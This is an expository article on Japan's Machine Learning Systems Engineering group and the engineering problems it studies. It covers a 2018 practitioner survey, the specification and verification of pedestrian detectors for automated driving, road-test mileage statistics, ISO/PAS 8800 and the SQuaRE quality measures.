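# Open engineering problems of machine-learning systems: research from and around Japan's MLSE group

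## The MLSE group and the problem it was set up to study

Machine learning systems engineering is the study of how to specify, build, test and maintain machine-learning systems, which are complete products containing one or more machine-learning models. A model is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code written by a programmer. In an automated driving system, for example, a model recognises road users and ordinary software works the brakes. Japan has a research group for the subject, the Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE), which is part of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST).

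In a December 2022 keynote, *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, Hiroshi Maruyama said the community was launched in 2017 to discuss which existing software engineering practices apply to machine learning and what is missing. In January 2018 Maruyama ran a workshop session on the subject with Takeo Imai and with Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka, both of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. In the session's abstract, *機械学習工学* ("Machine learning engineering"), Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) wrote that traditional software engineering had had "almost no effect" on machine-learning systems, that developers were relying on trial and error, and that the field needed a new paradigm. The community became a special interest group of JSSST that same year, with Ishikawa as its chair.

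Its organisers liked to compare their situation with the software crisis of half a century earlier. As Nogayama and Maruyama (2019), in *編集にअたって*

"From the editors" describes an earlier crisis, when software was spreading into civilian use and projects ran over budget, missed deadlines, were never finished or produced poor programs. Years of research then produced methods for working out what customers want, writing programs, running projects and checking quality. The piece argues that because engineers overcame that crisis, they should be able to overcome this one. The comparison is better as encouragement than as argument, because many of the earlier remedies depend on writing down what each part of a program must do and then checking the part against that description. Engineers have trouble producing such descriptions for machine learning.

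Some of the problems were commercial. In *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* ("A new software engineering for machine learning"), a 2018 issue of the institute's magazine NII Today, Ishikawa said that a firm hired to program a tax calculation can agree with its client beforehand on what the program is worth, but nobody knows how accurate a machine-learning model will be until it exists. Firms therefore begin with a trial version, and some fall into what Ishikawa called "proof-of-concept poverty", since no supplier can guarantee correct answers every time and a client can always complain afterwards that the accuracy is too low. Even after a successful trial, accuracy remains uncertain because the real data may differ from the trial data. Developers of ordinary software also had a customary sense of how much checking was enough for society to accept a product, but for machine learning they were still working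 this out.

Yoshioka wrote in the same issue that more than 70% of the community's participants came from companies. Software engineering research had been losing participants from industry, and Yoshioka feared that without them, academics would work on problems that nobody has.

A publicly funded research project, QAML, ran alongside the community. According to *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* ("Highly reliable machine-learning systems"), an undated NII poster by Ishikawa, Mahito Sugiyama and colleagues, the Japan Science and Technology Agency selected the project in fiscal 2018, Yoshioka led it, and it brought together 18 people from industry and 16 from academia. It aimed to develop an engineering discipline that could assure the quality of software with machine learning inside. The poster also lists the car-parts maker DENSO among the companies.

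Imai, of the company Idein, chaired the group after Ishikawa, according to JSSST's undated web page *各研究会の紹介* ("Introduction to the special interest groups"). MLSE holds winter and summer camps, and in 2022 it added a mentoring scheme for researchers who want to submit papers to international conferences. Imai (2022) announced the scheme in *MLSE Early Birds 2022 Summer*. MLSE also runs working groups. Under the rules in Maruyama (2024), *MLSE WG開設申請書* ("Application to open an MLSE working group"), each working group has one project with a goal achievable within three years, and the steering committee decides every summer whether the group continues. Maruyama's own working group, on search problems whose goals shift during the search, began in December 2024 and planned a session for the 2025 summer camp.

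### Deductive and inductive development

Conventional development is deductive, meaning that engineers derive each step from the one before. They first write a requirements specification, which states what a component must do and under what conditions. They then work out a design specification, which states how they will build the component to meet those requirements, and write the code from it. Engineers usually draw this process as a V-model, whose left arm runs down from requirements through design to code and whose right arm runs up through the tests. Each test checks the product against the specification at the same height on the left arm. If a test fails, an engineer can trace the failure to a line of code, and then to the requirement behind it.

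*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) uses the example of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a pedestrian is in its path. Only part of this function suits the V-model. "Brake if a pedestrian is ahead and the time to collision is below this threshold" is a rule, and an engineer can calculate the threshold, code it and test it. But the system must first decide from a camera image whether a pedestrian is there, and nobody knows how to write a rule for that. Pedestrians are young and old, and some carry bags or umbrellas, so any list of types will leave someone out.

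So engineers work from examples, which makes the process inductive. They choose a model structure, a formula f(x; θ) that turns an image x into an answer and whose parameters θ are not yet set. They collect training data, here images labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and an algorithm adjusts θ so that the formula's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Then they run the finished model on test data, which was not used in training, and count the correct answers. The values of θ now determine the rule the detector follows. The announcement of iMLSE's *1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (Nara, 2018) concludes that such behaviour is "intrinsically imperfect" and that engineers cannot in practice prove it correct by deduction.

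A test score is a weak substitute for the V-model's right arm. In common practice, as Kuwajima and colleagues point out, developers divide one collection of data into training data and test data. The two sets then resemble each other, but how either relates to the conditions on the road remains unknown. If a team photographed its streets almost entirely in daylight, a score of 95% would be almost no evidence of how the model performs on a wet road at night. Average accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse in some cases. In a diagram on the QAML poster by Ishikawa and colleagues, a model's overall accuracy goes up from 78% to 82% after developers enlarge the training data, while its weak areas shift and multiply. This hardly matters for a film recommender, but in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people, the worst case matters more than the average.

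Even a test set that matched the road perfectly would leave out robustness, which means that small changes in the input do not change the output drastically. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) gives one formal definition, in which a model is (ε, δ)-robust if, whenever two inputs differ by at most ε, the outputs differ by less than δ. Image recognition models can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight alterations that make the model answer wrongly, often with high confidence. Shin Nakajima of NII described two well-known cases in NII Today. Added noise made a model classify a panda as a gibbon, although people still saw only a panda. Black graffiti on a stop sign made another model read it as a speed limit, although a human driver would see the graffiti and still stop.

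The formal definition is too strict for a yes-or-no detector if it is applied to all inputs at once, because the answer has to change somewhere between a street with a pedestrian and the same street without one. It makes more sense to test around chosen images. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest starting from an image that the requirements cover, altering it artificially, and recording the largest radius of change within which the model still answers correctly. A detector could classify every test image correctly and still have a tiny radius around each one.

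Nakajima doubted that a manufacturer could simply rule out the awkward cases in the conditions of use. If it forbade automated driving on roads where signs have graffiti, a rainwater stain could still produce the same error and cause an accident, and it would be unclear who was responsible. The braking system has the same problem with every unusual coat and umbrella.

When the detector misses someone, engineers will want to know why. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave an output. Engineers can read every activation inside a neural network and still not understand what happened, which is what Kuwajima and colleagues mean by a black box. Nakajima added that the fault may lie in the data or in the learning algorithm, and that a faulty algorithm sometimes gives results that look right, so engineers often cannot locate the error from the output alone.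 One partial remedy is to cover one part of the image after another and see where the answer changes sharply, which shows the region it depends on. If that region is sensible and the answer is still marked wrong, the human label may be mistaken.

Deduction and induction are less distinct in practice than in theory. A trained detector still contains design decisions, because people choose the model structure and the training data, and hand-written programs have bugs that no test exposes. Ishikawa's stated goal in 2018 was to combine the two approaches, using hand-written rules to secure safety at the most important points. How much this can achieve depends on the kind of error. A rule can discard an implausible detection, but it cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian whom no sensor or model has reported. Discarding detections can also be dangerous. The iMLSE announcement cites the Uber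 self-driving car that hit a pedestrian although its sensors had detected her, reportedly because the software treated the detection as a false positive.

### Three works on the problem

Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed practitioners in June and July 2018, received 278 valid answers, and published the results in 2019. More than 40% of the participants answered that existing approaches do not work for quality assurance, a serious finding but milder than the founders' "almost no effect". Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, all at DENSO, mapped the open engineering problems of safety-critical machine-learning systems, using automated driving as their example. They presented a first version in 2018 and published the full paper in 2020, concluding that models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial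 Intelligence Systems*, by Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), examines which parts of SQuaRE, an international series of software quality standards, still make sense when the software learns from data. The DENSO researchers also checked SQuaRE in their paper, using a somewhat different method.

"Research agenda" fairly describes the three together, but no known MLSE document has that name. There is also no evidence that the DENSO authors were members of the group. The documented links between DENSO and the group are Kuwajima's paper with Ishikawa, who was MLSE's chair in 2018, and DENSO's place in the QAML project. DENSO slides by Nakagami and Kuwajima (2023), in *自動車の安全性を高めるためのAI品質* ("AI quality for improving car safety"), cite MLSE's website, which suggests that the company's engineers knew of the group's work but not that they were members.

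## What 278 practitioners said in 2018

MLSE's organisers believed that software engineering had fallen behind machine learning. In June and July 2018, two of them, Ishikawa and Yoshioka, surveyed practitioners to learn how many agreed. *How Do Engineers Perceive Difficulties in Engineering of Machine-Learning Systems?* (Ishikawa and Yoshioka, 2019) analyses 278 valid answers from people who had worked on machine-learning systems in practice.

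Respondents filled in a web form. According to the QAML poster, the organisers invited people through the MLSE community, software engineering research groups, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, mailing lists for data scientists, and social media. Manufacturers employed 31% of the respondents, software companies 23%, and information services companies 23%. By job, 34% worked in research and development, 26% in software development, and only 2% (five or six people) in quality management or assurance.

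The main question covered eight activities: making decisions with customers, collecting and managing training data, designing the architecture, testing and assuring quality, operating the system, finding and fixing problems, updating it, and managing the project. For each activity, respondents chose one of four statements or "don't know":

- Earlier ways of thinking hardly work, so engineers need fundamentally different ones.
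- Earlier ways of thinking still apply, but the methods, frameworks and tools are immature, which is probably a matter of time.
- Engineers can already use specialised methods, frameworks and tools to some extent.
- The usual methods, frameworks and tools are enough.

Engineers who think the old ideas fail need different research from those who think the tools are immature. Suppose a team retrains the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and wants to check that it still finds everyone it found before. The idea of regression testing applies unchanged, and the team may only lack software to track thousands of images and the model versions run on them, which somebody can build. But if the team wants to test the detector against its requirements specification, and nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, better software will not help. Researchers would have to work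 out what else could count as adequate testing.

The form defined "different" ways of thinking loosely enough to include ideas that had already been proposed but had never become mainstream. Metamorphic testing, which dates from the 1990s, would qualify. It checks whether a system's answers relate to each other as they should. For instance, a detector that finds a pedestrian in a photograph should still find one after the photograph is slightly brightened. Respondents could therefore call for different thinking without believing that anyone had to invent a new discipline. None of the statements suited someone who found that half of the old ideas worked, and anyone who blamed immature tools also had to agree that time would probably solve the problem.

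### The hardest activities and their causes

Respondents had the most difficulty with customer decisions and with testing and quality assurance, according to the summary of the main result in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024). Kuwajima and Ishikawa report that more than 40% of respondents, or at least 112 people, answered that existing approaches to quality assurance "do not work". The statement on the form was slightly weaker, saying that earlier thinking *hardly* works.

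The difficulty with customers fits what Ishikawa told NII Today that September about contracts in which neither side knows how accurate the model will be. Ishikawa wanted tools to help engineers and clients discuss this properly. Quality assurance covers much more than measuring accuracy. *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* ("Testing and verifying machine-learning systems"), a January 2019 article by MLSE members, argues that developers who release a product must be able to show that they built it properly, for example by checking that the code matches the intended design. A trained model often has no such design to compare it with.

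Ishikawa and Yoshioka identified imperfection, the lack of an oracle, and uncertainty as the main causes. Imperfection means that a model can always make mistakes. An oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, and for many uses of machine learning, such as film recommendation, nobody can clearly define the correct answer. Uncertainty means that engineers cannot deduce how a model will behave and have to run it to find out.

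Engineers have long built safe machines from imperfect parts by estimating how often each part fails and adding protection where the rate is too high. Uncertainty undermines that method, because a failure rate measured on test data may not hold elsewhere. Without an oracle, a team cannot count the failures at all. These causes lie in the technology rather than in a shortage of tools, which gives some support to the respondents who wanted a different way of thinking.

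The QAML poster shows several remedies that the NII researchers were already working on. One is to label test data with attributes such as "sunrise" or "cloudy" and specify how many images of each kind a test set needs, for example 2,000 misty ones. A team can then check the data against that specification and repeat the check when the data change. Another remedy uses a structured argument, a tree that breaks a claim about a system into sub-claims, each ending in evidence. Because an argument about a model's weak points may stop being valid when the model or its surroundings change, the researchers proposed linking it to monitoring and updating it continually. A third suggestion is to introduce a product in stages, first inside a factory, then on private grounds and only later on public roads, so that a team can start where the risks are low and the learning problem is easy. These remedies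 help a team describe uncertainty and limit its consequences, which may be as much as engineering can do, but they don't remove the causes.

### Qualities that mattered, past and future

Respondents also said which qualities had been important in their past projects and which they expected to be important in future ones.

| Quality | Past projects | Future projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convincing, explainable outputs | 71.0% | 64.7% |
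| Handling varied inputs | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Appealing, interesting or diverse outputs | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Long-term maintenance and adapting to change | 27.3% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Security | 11.4% | 23.0% |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% |

The chart's title and legend both put past projects first, which indicates that the left column covers past projects and the right column future ones. Every figure in the left column corresponds to a whole number of people out of 245, and every figure in the right column to a whole number out of 269. The larger total on the right is consistent with this reading, as some people may have had no project far enough along to judge and so could answer only about the future.

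If those totals are right, 174 people chose explainable outputs both times. The share would then have fallen from 71% to 64.7% only because more people answered, so the fall isn't evidence that practitioners expected explanations to matter less.

Some of the increase may come from people ticking more boxes when they imagine future work. The past figures add up to about 203% and the future figures to about 246%, so the average respondent named about two qualities for the past and two and a half for the future. But long-term maintenance, safety, security and privacy all grew by more than this general rise, and security doubled. One plausible reason is that many projects in 2018 were still trial versions, which do not have to last for years or withstand attackers.

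Explainable outputs were far ahead in both columns. Explainability is close to interpretability, but the survey item also covered whether people find the output convincing. An explanation can convince a customer and still be wrong about how the model works, so this figure may partly reflect the same trouble with customers.

Only about one in six respondents had worked on projects where safety mattered. Most responses therefore came from people whose systems were unlikely to injure anyone, so the survey may understate how hard it is to test an automated car.

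### Interviews with four companies

In February 2019 the QAML researchers interviewed two vendors that developed machine-learning systems and two client companies that commissioned and used them. According to the project's annual report for fiscal 2018, the researchers chose the four by analysing questionnaires that various organisations had already run, discussing the results in a workshop, and picking companies that stood out there. They then used the interviews to map problems and needs.

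The companies had no common way of assuring quality and needed general standards or guidelines. Each worked out case by case how to collect good data and how to judge whether a trained model and its algorithm were correct. They also found it hard to trace the cause of a wrong answer.

Handing work over was another difficulty. In an ordinary project, a team leaves its design documents and test data in an agreed form so that other people can run and improve the system later. For machine learning, there was little guidance on what to keep or how. This is more worrying because maintenance was expected to become more important. A team that inherits a detector without its training data, or without a record of why its predecessors chose those data, may be unable to retrain it safely.

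The interviews are valuable for their detail, and the handover problem in particular is more specific than anything in the questionnaire's list of activities. But interviews with four companies cannot show how common a problem is, and they are not an independent check on the survey because the researchers chose the companies after studying existing questionnaires.

### How far the answers can be trusted

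If the 278 respondents were a random sample, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 278) ≈ 0.058). But they chose to take part, and many heard of the survey through a community founded by people who thought the old methods inadequate. If only 25% of all practitioners believed the old thinking had failed, but they were twice as likely as others to fill in the form, they would make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40%, of the respondents. Nobody knows whether the bias was that large, and the response rate can't be calculated because the invitations were open, on mailing lists and social media.

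The ranking of the eight activities is more reliable than the percentages. The same people judged every activity, so general pessimism would have raised the figures for architecture and project management as well as testing. People who follow software engineering research may well be especially pessimistic about testing, though, and that would distort the ranking.

Another weakness is that so few respondents worked in quality assurance. Developers know something about testing because they test their own work, but some of those who rejected the existing approaches may never have used them seriously. A data scientist who has only computed accuracy scores and a specialist in safety testing could choose the same statement and mean quite different things by it.

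The survey measured how difficult people found their work. It did not count defects, accidents or abandoned projects. A team that tests thoroughly may find testing harder than a careless team does. Respondents also did not rate the same activities for ordinary software, where customers and suppliers have disputes too. Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor, recalled in NII Today the lawsuit that Suruga Bank brought against IBM over a core banking system, in which the two sides seemed to have understood the project very differently.

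Wan, Xia and colleagues (2019) compared the development of machine-learning systems with that of other software in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* They interviewed 14 people, surveyed 342 more in 26 countries, and found significant differences, including in requirements, design and testing. This makes it less likely that the Japanese respondents were just voicing the usual complaints of software developers, although this study also relies on what practitioners report.

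### Later surveys

Kalinowski and colleagues ran the closest later equivalent, an international survey with 188 complete responses from 25 countries. They asked about current practices and problems in each phase of a project, from understanding the customer's problem to monitoring the finished model. They estimated the precision of their percentages by bootstrapping, which draws many new samples at random from the existing answers and measures how much the percentages vary. Bootstrapping cannot correct for who chose to answer, so their survey has the same basic weakness as the Japanese one.

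Even so, the results overlap. Kalinowski and colleagues found that managing customers' expectations and matching requirements to the available data were among the main difficulties in requirements work. Explainability was again among the qualities that practitioners paid most attention to. Many of the models in use had no monitoring, which is troubling because uncertainty about untested inputs is one of the main causes of difficulty. Trouble with customers appeared in both surveys, despite their different questions and mostly different countries, which suggests that it is not peculiar to Japanese contracts.

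*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), a wider review by Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, found similar difficulties. It collected 50 interview and survey studies involving more than 4,758 practitioners and grouped 520 passages about difficulties. Requirements and quality assurance were both among the seven broad areas where practitioners struggled. The review counts the studies that mention a problem. That count depends partly on what researchers chose to ask and does not show how serious the problem is. Nahar and colleagues thought that practices had settled and that this kind of research was approaching saturation, but their search ended with 2022, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

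More recent work has tended to be narrower. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) asked practitioners 25 questions about problems in running systems and how they detect and handle those problems. The researchers contacted people directly on LinkedIn and added four questions in the second round to check respondents' attention and experience. Those checks can remove careless or unqualified answers, though people with strong views may still be the most likely to reply. The subject corresponds to the operating and updating activities in the 2018 survey, but respondents were not asked to choose between failed ideas and immature tools. Kalinowski and colleagues did not ask this either, so these surveys cannot show whether the 40% who had given up on the old thinking in quality assurance would be a larger or smaller group today.

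## The open problems in specifying, designing and verifying models and systems

Many practitioners in the 2018 survey thought that existing approaches to quality assurance did not work, but a questionnaire could not show where in development those approaches fail. In their 2020 paper, Kuwajima and colleagues looked for the failures in three steps, requirement, design and verification, at the level of both the machine-learning model and the complete system around it. Their 2018 workshop version had a third level for subsystems, such as perception and planning, and treated operation as a separate step.

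The three authors, engineers at a car-parts company, reviewed the problems and the literature themselves, using automated driving as the example. They ran no experiment and described no panel of outside experts. When they write that their "results show" four characteristics of machine-learning models, they mean conclusions they reached by reasoning. This is a reasonable way to organize the problems, but another team might have grouped them differently.

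### Test data as a requirements specification

In deductive development, engineers write the requirements first and derive the tests from them. Machine-learning teams that randomly split one dataset into training and test data skip that step, so their test score measures only how well the model performs on data from the same source. If all the images show streets in summer, collecting ten times as many would make the score more precise but no more relevant to winter. This lack of a requirements specification, which would state the conditions the model must handle, is the first of the four characteristics.

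Kuwajima and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that engineers would first write down the expected conditions and their shares, set a required performance for each condition, and only then collect test data to match. The test data specification would then serve as the model's requirements specification.

In the paper's example, fine days make up 40% of the data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. Suppose the test data contain 500 pedestrians in the same proportions, with 300 in daytime images and 200 in night-time images. The second model in the table is hypothetical and does not come from the paper.

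| | Day (300 pedestrians) | Night (200 pedestrians) | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requirement | 270 (90%) | 170 (85%) | 440 (88%) |
| Invented model | 294 (98%) | 146 (73%) | 440 (88%) |

The invented model matches the required average exactly but fails the specification because it misses 54 people at night, when at most 30 misses are allowed. If winter raised the share of night driving from 40% to 60%, its average would fall to 83%, while the average of a model that just met both requirements would fall only to 87%. Operational data change over time, as Kuwajima and colleagues stress. A team can detect the change only if it has recorded the conditions it originally assumed.

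The example is simpler than a real specification would have to be. Its performance tables have only two categories, pedestrian and vehicle, so they cover a pedestrian mistaken for a vehicle but not a pedestrian the model fails to detect, or a false detection on an empty road.

The proposal calls for test data that accurately reflects real conditions, but it also gives worst-case performance priority over average performance in safety-critical systems. These aims conflict because test data that matches real-world proportions has the fewest images of the rarest condition. Only 50 of the 500 pedestrians appear on rainy nights, so a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A team could collect far more rainy-night images than the proportions call for and then weight the results when it calculates the average. The specification would need to set a minimum number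 of examples for each condition as well as a share.

It is harder to know when the list of conditions is complete. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision, had 1,469 entries when Kuwajima and colleagues wrote, all entered by hand. Conditions also combine. Ten attributes with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, too many to photograph. Yasuoka had helped develop a measure of coverage that counts only combinations of a few attributes at a time. Taken in pairs, the same ten attributes give 405 combinations, and one image covers 45 of them. But testing pairs can miss a danger that arises only when rain, low sun and a reflective coat coincide.

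### Design, robustness and interpretability

The second characteristic is the lack of a design specification. Engineers use machine learning to set the parameters because they cannot work out the values themselves, so they cannot specify those values in advance. Kuwajima and colleagues call this limitation "essential and unavoidable". Engineers can still design the training data, which the authors suggest treating as a large, indirect part of the design specification. For example, if a model failed at night, a team would look for the kinds of night scene it got wrong, collect more of them and train it again. The authors knew of no widely accepted process for doing this.

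They also want teams to record the model structure, the training data and the training settings, including the random number seeds, so that others can reproduce the model. This is sound practice, but a team can reproduce a model without having designed its behaviour. Nobody can work out from a million labelled photographs whether a detector will notice a man carrying a ladder, in the way an engineer can work out from a braking rule what a car will do.

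The repair loop also risks gradually fitting the model to the test data. If the team chooses new training data by studying the model's failures on the test data, the test score stops being independent evidence. Developers usually use a third dataset, the validation data, for such decisions. The paper omits validation data "for simplicity", but any team that adopted the scheme would have to add it.

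The other two characteristics, lack of robustness and lack of interpretability, come up during verification because a test score does not measure either. The paper therefore adds a separate check of such properties after the ordinary test.

Some of the tools for this come from theoretical computer science. Verification tools try to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, and falsification tools search for a counterexample. A solver called Reluplex can do both for networks built from a common, simple kind of unit. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds, and a proof covers only a property that someone has stated formally. It is easy to state mathematically that no change below a given size flips the model's answer, but hard to state that the model finds every pedestrian, because nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The missing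 requirements specification therefore limits the proofs too, which makes it the most basic of the four gaps.

For interpretability, the paper cites methods such as LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to a complex model's behaviour near a single input. A developer could use it to see what the detector relied on when it failed on a night scene, before deciding which images to collect. The explanation holds only near that input, so it helps more with debugging than with assurance.

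### From the model to the vehicle

At the system level, requirements begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. A carmaker can limit the domain by area, road type, traffic and speed. These limits guide the choice of test data for the model, since a car that never drives in snow needs no snowy test images. But Kuwajima and colleagues found no standard way to define a domain, and they described the types of roads, traffic lights and road users as uncountable.

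They thought highly of PEGASUS, a joint project of German carmakers, suppliers, research institutes and certification organisations, which described driving scenarios at three levels of detail. Engineers might first write that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. They would then give ranges and distributions for the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, and finally draw one value for each to produce a test that a simulator can run. This method varies known scenarios very efficiently, but unknown ones still have to come from test drives and from cars already on the market.

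The paper uses a principle from engineers at Google, "change anything, change everything", to explain why machine-learning systems are hard to design. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct the code for night-time detection without changing the daytime code. Retraining a model on extra night images can shift all its parameters, which may also change daytime detection and the errors that the surrounding software was built to catch. The paper therefore calls for architectures that can meet a new requirement without changing the model.

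One of their suggestions is to enclose the model in rule-based safeguards. For example, a rule that lowers the car's top speed after dark makes it less dangerous when the model fails to detect a pedestrian.

Another is redundancy, which depends on the components failing at different times. Suppose two detectors each miss 15% of pedestrians at night, and the car brakes if either one detects somebody. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, or four or five people out of 200. If they always miss the same people, they miss 30 out of 200, as one detector would. Two models trained on similar photographs may well be close to the second case. Kuwajima and colleagues suggested in 2018 that engineers check a redundant design before the costly work of training, by assuming an error rate for each model. The calculation is easy, but the result depends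 heavily on an assumption about shared failures that nobody can check until the models exist.

### Why road testing takes so long

Field operation testing, which means driving the vehicle on real roads, tests the whole system at once and requires no list of scenarios. The trouble is that deaths are rare. If the true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below F, a tester needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 1 − C, which gives

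n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For 95% confidence, n is about 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, arrived at the same figure and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

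That is the best case, with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Driving that far would take the same fleet 400 years.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Developers update their software constantly, and if a change to one part can affect the whole system, miles driven by last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. A strict tester would restart the count after each retraining. Adding the miles together instead assumes that the updates made nothing worse, which is part of what the test was supposed to establish.

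Kuwajima and colleagues thought such a simple statistical test might not reflect actual conditions. They wanted to cut the mileage by simulating ordinary driving and staging rare situations on test courses. Much of the evidence would then come from the simulator, which has to resemble the road closely enough for its results to be valid.

### The evidence from the road in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is almost the theoretical 275 million, but it does not complete the proof, because the calculation requires miles without a death and Waymo does not report deaths separately. The company considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result. Its comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, whereas the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million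 miles covers all American roads. Waymo also pools miles from many software releases, which is the more lenient way to count them.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles, and the evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

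These figures come from the company itself, but outsiders have also found a large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police. The researchers therefore had to read the crash reports from those years and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. According to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, this method is unsustainable as fleets grow.

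Only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage and so covers every company that files reports. This comparison does not show how often a company's cars crash.

The road evidence is now good for one company's cars in particular places, but it does not solve the problem Kuwajima and colleagues posed, which was how to show that a vehicle is safe before it carries passengers. Waymo itself decides whether a new release is safe enough by using a safety case, a formal argument with evidence that it prepares before deployment, rather than the crash comparison.

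### Standards for AI in vehicles

Kuwajima and colleagues wanted standards so that outside bodies would not have to judge each company's process separately. A company that follows its own process must either risk being misunderstood or disclose confidential details of its development.

The closest answer so far is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024). Japan's standards body holds the secretariat of the responsible committee. Much of its structure resembles that of the 2020 DENSO paper. The standard has clauses on deriving safety requirements for AI, defining the range of inputs, and setting requirements for datasets before designing and verifying them. Operation, the step that the DENSO paper dropped, has its own clause, which includes collecting field data and renewing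 approval after retraining.

However, the committee wrote that it could not give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Instead, it asks each project to build its own assurance argument. The document gives companies and assessors a common vocabulary and list of topics, but somebody still has to judge each argument on its merits, which is much of what Kuwajima and colleagues hoped to avoid. It is a Publicly Available Specification, not yet a full international standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

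### When nobody can list the conditions

The scheme assumes that engineers can list the conditions of use in advance. This is already difficult for roads, and much more so for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in the March 2025 revision of its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* ("Guide to evaluation perspectives on AI safety"), notes that the inputs and outputs of generative AI vary widely, and that people may use a system for much broader purposes than it was designed for. A table of weather and time of day has no obvious equivalent for a model that people might use both to draft a contract and to comfort a teenager.

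The required performance is also hard to write down. In a fiscal 2025 document of the AI Quality Management Initiative (AIQMI), a Japanese industry consortium, Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI writes that developers could define the criterion for older tasks, such as image classification and demand forecasting, as a measure of accuracy. By contrast, the criteria for text from language models are usually vague, and some, such as ethics, are extremely difficult to quantify. The "90% of pedestrians" in the DENSO example depends on agreement about what counts as a pedestrian, and people agree much less about what counts as a good answer.

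Japanese guidelines therefore describe abilities rather than conditions. According to 2025 slides by Mitsubishi Electric, the QA4AI group's guideline assesses conversational AI on qualities such as factual accuracy and following instructions, partly with broad benchmarks, but has no settled method for assessing creativity and diversity. In March 2026, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) issued a guideline for multimodal AI, which handles text and images together. According to AIST slides, the guideline sorts the expected abilities into levels and adds a measure of how well a system matches things across text and images. A score for an ability is useful but, as with the random split, its relation to any particular use is unknown.

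The guideline also works through three specific applications, where part of the older scheme becomes usable again. A railway company that builds an assistant for timetable questions can list the languages, the kinds of question and the likely misunderstandings, and set a required performance for each. Passengers can still ask about other things, so the company also needs to test how the assistant handles requests outside the list.

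Kuwajima and colleagues expected engineers to derive the requirements for the car's detector from the requirements for the car. The supplier of a general-purpose model can't do this for most of the systems that will use it, because they don't exist yet when it trains the model. The railway company may never see the training data that were supposed to stand in for a design specification, and it has to test its assistant all over again when the supplier replaces the model.

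## Measuring quality when the software is learned from data

A carmaker choosing between two pedestrian detectors needs a way to measure quality, and so does a railway company that retests its assistant whenever the model changes. For ordinary software, engineers can use SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series of standards, which defines the components of software quality and gives formulas for measuring them. The DENSO researchers checked which of those formulas still work when the software contains trained models, as did Kuwajima and Ishikawa, and the two groups' results do not fully agree.

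### From quality model to quality measure element

SQuaRE has the structure of a tree. At the top are four quality models: product quality, quality in use, data quality and IT service quality. Each model divides into characteristics, and most characteristics divide into sub-characteristics. Below these are the quality measures, which are formulas, and the quantities that enter the formulas are quality measure elements. One branch runs from product quality to functional suitability, then to functional correctness, and ends in this measure:

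functional correctness = 1 − A / B

Here A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. If a tax program has 40 functions and two give wrong results, it scores 1 − 2/40, or 0.95.

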